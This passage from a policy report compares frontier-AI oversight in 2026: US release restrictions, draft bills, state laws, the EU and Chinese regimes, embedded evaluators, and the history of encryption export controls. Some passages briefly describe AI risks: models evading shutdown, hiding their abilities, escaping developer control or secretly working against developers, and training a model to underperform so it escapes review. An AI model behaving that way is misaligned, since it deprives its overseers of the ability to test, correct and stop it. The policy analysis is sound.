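- **7 July:** OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, and it went ahead on that date.

The participants disagree about who was in control. In his memo, Altman described the government approving customers one at a time. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) more cautiously described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Shortly before the launch, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the companies. That is legally correct, since nothing in the executive order obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose two products overnight, so it is hard to regard its agreement as voluntary.

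It is also unclear how much the thirteen days improved safety. The Next Web (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks. But much of the safety work came earlier, including more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks on the model's safeguards. OpenAI's tests found that the model could identify bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

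Staging makes sense for this kind of risk because a few weeks of exclusive access could give defenders time to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers can use the same model to find them. OpenAI objected that the preview also kept the model from other defenders. The executive order says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should have access to such tools, but few of them would be among the first 20 customers.

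### A framework the public could not read

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework meant to replace improvised requests like these. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day more than ten companies came to the White House to go over it.

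*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that officials shared the framework only with the companies at the meeting. Officials also told the companies that the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, which casts some doubt on how final the framework was. The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were jointly leading the work.

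CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. There is therefore little public evidence of how well it works, and the best-documented review, of GPT-5.6, took place before the framework existed. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the system is voluntary in name only, because a company cannot refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

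In October Mingyan Liu criticised the design in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. There are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes that the government publish such criteria, and that the NSA's assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers.

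The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly and escape review. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, which determine which companies can use a powerful product before their competitors.

### The request about cryptography research

In early December the government tried to restrict research rather than a release. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography used on the internet.

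In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

A release review could not have handled this case, because the companies already had the dangerous knowledge. The NSA's request was closer to a cap on research, but limited to one subject. It would give up much less than a general slowdown, but it can help only if others don't make the same discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country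 or a few companies.

### Proposals for a legal power to block

Anthropic responded to the June order by repeating that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Its proposal, published two days earlier, would let the government block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and would tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The rules would apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The proposal named four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development (Quartz, 2026).

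In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It is narrower than the June proposal. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describe how it would work:

- The government could stop the release or use of a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
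- The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.
- An independent evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.
- Commerce would then take the evidence to the federal district court in Washington, where a judge would decide.
- No other department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

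The three causes do not include a danger that was on the June list, that AI might speed up its own development. The last provision matters as much as the threshold, because a law with that wording would probably have prevented Lutnick from taking Fable 5 offline by letter. The bill would therefore take away a power that the government has used, as well as grant a new one.

Neither of the releases that the government restricted in June would clearly have met this standard. Anthropic said the evidence against Fable 5 was a handful of minor flaws, and OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 could not complete a serious attack by itself. Both companies were describing their own products, and the government may have known more. But officials who have to show a judge that a catastrophe is imminent can't delay a model just to finish testing it, which is roughly what Lutnick wanted to do with GPT-5.6.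 The standard is reasonable for a ban with no end date, but it is too strict for a delay of two to four weeks that is meant to find out whether there is a danger.

Members of Congress have gone further in several bills. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators, who included Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were close to an agreement when disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, and wanted the law to require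 companies to disclose their risks publicly.

A "Kill Switch" bill would let the homeland security secretary, the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary shut down or slow a model. According to FindLaw, they could act if the model tried to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown, or if it caused 10 deaths or more than $100 million in damage. These thresholds are lower than those in Anthropic's draft, but they refer to harm that has already happened.

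Amodei's November outline uses capability thresholds, so it depends less on proving that harm is close than the bill his company was circulating a month earlier did. An evaluator can measure a capability before anyone is in danger, whereas proving an imminent threat usually requires evidence about what someone is about to do with that capability. The outline is therefore more demanding than the bill.

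### Which harms would count

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft, and its definitions show what they leave out. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

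- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people could not get from public sources
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property. This table applies the three US standards to some invented cases:

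| Case | Review under the executive order | FRONTIER Act's definition | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model could help someone make a pathogen that kills thousands | No | Yes | Yes, if imminent |
| A model could carry out a cyberattack costing $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes, if imminent |
| Criminals use a model for 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each | No | No | Probably not |
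| A model doubles the speed of its developer's research | No | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| A million office workers lose their jobs to a model | No | No | No |

The frauds also cost $2 billion in total, but they are not a single incident. Mass job loss does not qualify for more basic reasons. The lost wages could be large enough, since about 17,000 clerks on $60,000 a year earn $1 billion between them. But an employer who replaces them with software has not carried out an attack, and the software is doing what its developer and customer want. Lost future wages are also hard to describe as damaged property. Displaced workers tend to die younger, as Davis and von Wachter noted, but a judge could not count those deaths because they do not result from a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape.

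European law covers a wider range of harms than US bills do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU's approach includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights, environmental harm and large-scale manipulation, while US bills set high thresholds for deaths or economic damage. The EU list does not include job losses either, though a regulator could interpret a term such as "societal risk" more broadly than a list of weapons.

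A legislature could add unemployment to the grounds for blocking a model, but officials would find the standard hard to apply. Evaluators can test for cyber risk in days by giving the model some software and seeing whether it breaks in, but to test for job losses they would have to predict what thousands of employers will do over several years. Economists can't yet agree on how many jobs earlier models have eliminated, even with payroll records from after their release.

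### Release restrictions as labour policy

The US imposed both of its 2026 restrictions for security reasons. The executive order's review does not cover employment, and Anthropic's June proposals put job losses in a separate framework from the power to block releases. Nothing in these cases suggests that officials delayed a model to protect jobs.

Amodei more recently linked the two subjects, saying in December that employment risks may constrain the speed of AI deployment in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026). He also opposed a pause by the US industry alone. The article paraphrases him briefly and does not identify the interview, so it is unclear whether he was predicting that public anger about jobs will slow deployment or recommending that the government slow it for workers' sake. A prediction is somewhat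 more likely, because his published proposals for workers rely on wage insurance and similar support.

Delays as short as those of 2026 would protect very little income. Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 a year and her employer would replace her on the day a new model goes on sale. A 13-day delay would preserve about $2,100 of her pay, and a 30-day delay about $4,900. Those sums matter to a household, but few employers act on the first day, so most workers would gain less or nothing.

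Workers also could not have planned around the 2026 restrictions, because these had no announced end date. Anthropic did not know when its models would be available again, and OpenAI promised a general release only "in the coming weeks".

Staged access could make things worse for some workers. Giving 20 trusted companies early access helps defenders prepare for cyberattacks, but it would also give those companies a cheaper way of working than their competitors have. They might take customers from those competitors, whose employees could lose their jobs because of a model their own employer isn't yet allowed to buy. A government that wanted to protect workers would have to choose the early users differently, perhaps starting with hospitals or firms that can't fill their vacancies. It would then be deciding which businesses may use a general-purpose tool, which is a much larger task than checking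 a model for security risks.

Older models would stay on sale too. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other models kept working. So during a release delay, customers go without only the new model's advantage over the best one already available. If the government had held back Claude Fable 5.2, for example, customers could have kept using the older Claude Opus 5.5, which passed about half as many freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index.

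### Internal use and open weights

A release restriction also leaves the developer free to use its own model. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which excludes the developer's staff. The act still takes internal use into account, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying one.

The export-control order against Anthropic was an exception, though probably not an intended one. It covered foreign nationals on the company's staff, so it also cut off some use of Mythos 5 inside the company. When the government first relaxed the order, these employees regained access before most customers did. If the government had been worried about AI speeding up AI development, it would have restored customers' access first.

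Blocking works worst on open-weight models because nobody can recall published weights, so the government has to act before publication. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by giving the publication of an existing model's weights as an example of a change that may call for a new risk assessment. But the White House exempted open-weight models from its voluntary tests, although testing before release matters most for them.

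Customers who lose access to an American model can also turn to a downloadable foreign one. After the June order, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. He added that no other country came close to the United States in data centres or chip production. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis put China about six months behind as of January. If that gap still holds and Chinese developers keep publishing their weights, delaying an American release by much more than six months would withhold little from anyone willing to use a Chinese model.

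## Permitting development under oversight: what the rules require and can stop

A government can let developers train and release frontier models without delay, on condition that they assess the risks, disclose what they find and accept inspection. The United States, the European Union and China all rely mainly on this approach. But officials learn much more in some places than in others, and only some can stop a developer from going ahead.

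### The case for oversight without delay

A delay withholds a model from everyone, including researchers who would have used it to look for new drugs. Under oversight, they get it as soon as it is ready. Officials' mistakes also do less damage, because requiring an unnecessary report wastes some of a developer's staff time rather than needlessly keeping a model from every user for six months.

Under oversight, every developer above a certain size reports its tests and accidents, so officials can concentrate on whichever model causes trouble. They don't have to predict which model will be dangerous, as they do when they set a compute cap or a waiting period.

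Governments can then tighten the rules as evidence arrives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, but it didn't know how the danger would appear or how to test for it. Detailed rules might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real risks, whereas disclosure would supply evidence for better rules later. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. He modelled his testing proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers but doesn't limit how fast manufacturers develop new ones.

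Oversight works only if legislators can tighten the rules about as fast as models improve. New York's governor first signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a law that takes a year to come into force will apply to models quite different from those its drafters had in mind. Oversight also leaves employers free to automate, so workers would need help from other policies.

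### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems without permission.
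2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The voluntary AI safety accord that Trump unveiled organises risk controls much as large banks do. It also covers training, so an auditor could find a problem well before release, but it creates no legal duty. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks the accord, and noted that companies seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

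Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

The text says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering it. The most concrete step so far is the Super Intelligence Force's deadline of 31 December for developers to hire outside safety auditors. A company that broke its public promise might also face claims that it had deceived customers or investors, but that is an indirect way to enforce a safety agreement.

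### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers.

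The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a company that promises a test and then skips it has broken the law. But the company also chooses the capability thresholds in its framework, so it could write an undemanding framework and fully comply with it.

Unusually, SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Large developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. The public can't request these summaries or the incident reports, because both are exempt from California's public records law (SB 53, Counsel Stack). The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that violates SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), but can't use the law to keep a model off the market.

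New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. It would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version they passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, doesn't include that ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the new maximum fines as $1 million and $3 million.

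What remains of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's SB 53, with the same revenue threshold. According to the law firm Davis Polk, all frontier developers must publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a framework. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

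The larger difference is that New York is setting up a specialised office inside its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that large developers fund the office through fees and that it can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. The office can therefore respond to new evidence without waiting for the legislature, and the case for adjustable oversight depends on that ability.

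### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, explain the model to businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that were already on sale have until August 2027 to comply.

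The provider of a model that poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It has to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

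On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how willing it is to confront a large American company.

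Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. But the Act mainly regulates models on the European market, so the Commission would have much less authority over a model that a developer used only to help build its successor.

### China's registration before launch

Developers in China need something close to permission to release some generative AI services to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the system with provincial offices.

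The accompanying technical standard requires a developer to compile at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and inaccurate information. When the developer's staff check a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. Most of the risks concern what a model writes, so a model could pass while being very good at hacking or at hiding its behaviour from its developer.

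The interim measures exempt research and internal use that isn't offered as a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators have shown interest in wider dangers, and a government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of human control, but it isn't binding. A general AI law has appeared in some of the State Council's legislative plans since 2023 but not others, and China had not passed one by December 2026.

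### Six tests for oversight

Companies can file reports for years without anyone reading them. Oversight is more than nominal if

- outsiders can examine a model before staff or customers rely on it
- a measurable condition determines which models the rules cover
- someone outside the company can order a stop
- the overseers have the skill to understand what they see
- breaking the rules costs enough to matter
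- the public can read enough of the findings to judge them.

| Test | White House accord | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access before use | Partly: auditors check controls during training, but the company picks them | No: the state gets documents, not the model | No: the same as California | Partly: the Commission can demand access but doesn't approve releases | Yes for public services, no for internal use |
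| Defined trigger | No: news reports mention no threshold | Yes: 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Yes: much the same as California | Yes: 10²⁵ operations | Yes: a public service that could influence opinion, though officials judge which ones could |
| Power to order a stop | No: it is voluntary | No: the state can seek fines | No: the final text has no bar on unsafe releases | Yes: the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Yes: officials can refuse registration or suspend a service |
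| Skilled staff | Depends on the auditor | Doubtful: reports go to an emergency agency | Too early: a new office starts work in 2027 | Yes: a dedicated AI Office and a panel of outside scientists | Partly: the regulator specialises in online content |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines under cybersecurity and data laws |
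| Published findings | Not required | Company reports, but incident reports stay confidential | Company reports, and the office can require more | A training-data summary, while fuller risk reports go to the Commission | A list of registered services, without test results |

China and the EU pass the most tests, but the number passed is a poor guide to how much safety a regulatory system provides. Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market, though mainly because of what it might say about politics. California can't stop any model, but it is the only one of the five jurisdictions with a working legal duty to report on risks from internal use.

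The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue, while the EU could fine it $1.5 billion. A small fine can still matter if the publicity would hurt the company, but it won't deter a company that expects to earn billions by releasing a model a month early.

None of the five gives officials clear power to stop a developer from using a model internally. Outsiders who want to know what happens at that stage depend mostly on access that companies grant voluntarily.

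### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive information but can't veto their conclusions.

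Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other partners, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or settled how to fund them.

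OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose a refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

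The fullest findings so far come from METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

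METR estimated the speed of Anthropic's progress and compared the company's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the confidential version, the company gave a best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

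METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public document could not have known how close the company thought it was to that threshold. The discovery is modest, but embedded evaluators are supposed to make discoveries of this kind.

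Readers have to take much of the rest on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR's benchmark analysis alone puts progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method, so METR's conclusion that the rate roughly doubled relies partly on evidence that nobody else can examine.

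A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no agreed safety standards to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she adds that companies' claims about losing control of their models are usually too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have evaluators work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that outside experts could form their own view of the risk and of the evaluators.

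### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, where they can demand internal records and question staff. The examiners keep what they learn confidential, so a bank can't refuse to show them a document because a competitor might see it. The same arrangement would let officials read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

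Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without that authority will end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent while sitting beside engineers who earn several times as much, because he expects them to apply for the same jobs eventually. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

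The Enron comparison is unfair to METR in one respect. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, whereas METR took no money from Anthropic and published a finding that embarrassed the company. But Karpf is right about authority, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after the next embarrassing finding, and a less confident company might never agree to one.

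Regulators with legal authority may still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that the supervisors had seen problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. They had access, skill and legal power, but no rule required them to escalate after a certain number of warnings. An AI law that gave evaluators access without specifying which findings lead to a stop could fail in the same way.

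### Federal preemption of state laws

Congress could pass a law that overrides SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is known as preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes SB 53 as a possible model for other states while federal standards are lacking.

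That December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could. The draft that senators negotiated in September 2026 would have preempted state laws and given the federal government power to block unsafe models.

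Supporters of preemption argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state. If each state has its own rules, a developer has to follow the strictest, so legislators in California or New York set policy for people who never voted for them. Supporters also argue that preparing fifty kinds of report takes up lawyers' time without improving safety. They add that the federal government has classified information about threats and that only it can negotiate with China.

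Opponents answer that Congress has passed no comparable safety law, so preemption now would remove state rules without replacing them. States can also try different rules and copy the ones that work. New York, for example, rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, and Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in 2026.

California's and New York's frontier safety laws differ mainly in deadlines and in who receives the reports, so the complaint about fifty different rulebooks is weak so far for frontier safety. It is stronger for state AI laws in general, which cover subjects ranging from health insurance to advertising. But a preemption law broad enough to override those could also cancel Illinois's ban on replacing community college teachers with AI and end other states' attempts to make employers disclose AI-related layoffs. For workers, the scope of preemption may matter more than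 anything else in a federal safety law.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes federal preemption of state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposed framework. Even then, it wants states to keep their power over subjects the federal law doesn't cover, such as child safety. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states add to it. Developers would still face some differences between states, but a weak federal law could no longer override a stronger state one.

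### The charge that companies write their own rules

Karpf is suspicious of Anthropic's support for many of these measures. He argues that the company consistently favours regulation that gives it an advantage, because it already does the testing and auditing it wants to make compulsory, while its rivals would have to pay to catch up. He would rather the government used powers it already has, and cites the former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

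Revenue thresholds exempt start-ups but don't fully remove the advantage that fixed compliance costs give larger developers. If compliance cost $20 million a year for any company above $500 million in revenue, a developer just over that threshold would spend about 4% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%.

Companies can also support rules that sound strict but require little of them for now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework. The framework looks like a list of obligations, but the most important ones, such as evaluations for severe risks, can't begin until someone takes earlier steps that OpenAI didn't state.

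Amodei's idea of a "race to the top" offers a reply. A company voluntarily adopts a safety practice and shows that it works, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to copy it. On this view, good rules would naturally resemble what the most careful company already does. Anthropic's June framework would also let the government block Anthropic's own models and fine it a share of its worldwide revenue, which would be an odd request if the company only wanted to burden competitors.

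The charge has more force against the bill Anthropic circulated in October, which would have removed the kind of power the Commerce Department had used against the company in June. The industry is also divided. A political group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, while Anthropic supported the law.

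Legislators can hardly write sensible rules for frontier models without help from the companies that build them. But they can take those companies' advice on how to test a model without letting them choose the testers, set the penalties or decide what the public may read. The accord leaves most of those choices to the companies. New York's new office is better designed in this respect, because developers will pay for their supervisors but not choose them.

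## Export controls on encryption, computers and chips: what they delayed

For decades, the United States has used export controls to try to delay other countries' access to products that its own companies may freely build and sell at home. These controls show how long a limit on a fast-improving product lasts, who gets around it, and what it costs the companies that obey, although they were not designed to slow technology in general.

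### How an export control works

The rules for AI chips have the five parts that most export controls share:

1. *A listed item.* The Commerce Department keeps a numbered list of controlled products. Advanced AI chips are entry 3A090, and computers containing them are 4A090.
2. *A technical threshold.* A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800.
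3. *A licence.* A company that wants to export a chip above the limit has to apply, and officials may approve, refuse or attach conditions.
4. *A destination.* The rule covers some countries and not others, and often follows the buyer's headquarters as well as the delivery address.
5. *An enforcer.* The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigates violations, but it relies on sellers to check their customers first.

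The chip rules also apply outside the United States. A Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's chips, but US law covers them because the company uses American technology to make them. Reselling the chips later from Malaysia to China can also require a licence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on several abilities they don't provide: checking who uses a chip after the sale, noticing when it moves on through a third country, and stopping a barred buyer from renting the same computing power or combining many weaker chips.

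### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the US government classed most encryption products as munitions, and the State Department licensed their export. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

Netscape used 128-bit keys in the American version of its web browser and 40-bit keys in the version for foreign customers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in about nine days, but it would have needed about 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key.

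The controls hardly delayed anyone determined to have strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP reached other countries over the internet soon after its release in 1991, and an Australian programmer later distributed a patch that gave the export version of Netscape full-strength keys. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that the controls failed. They did fail to contain encryption methods, but that conclusion slightly understates their effect on ordinary users, most of whom never change what comes with their browser and so got strong encryption perhaps five years late.

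American companies had to maintain two versions of their products and lost customers who wanted the stronger encryption. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast a cost of $35–96 billion over five years, though nobody could test the forecast once the policy changed. Support for the weak keys also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick more than a third of secure web servers with trusted certificates into using export-grade keys of the kind used in the 1990s.

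The first big change, in November 1996, moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put it into effect on 30 December. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. But encryption was still controlled, and under the president's order, as the Code of Federal Regulations records it, officials did not have to lift a control just because foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere. *Executive Order 13026* (Clinton, 1996) and its accompanying memorandum also allowed encryption to be moved back to the munitions list.

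Meanwhile, the controls were being challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because the government required him to get a licence before publishing the program's source code online. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. The full appeals court decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first, so the panel's ruling never became binding precedent.

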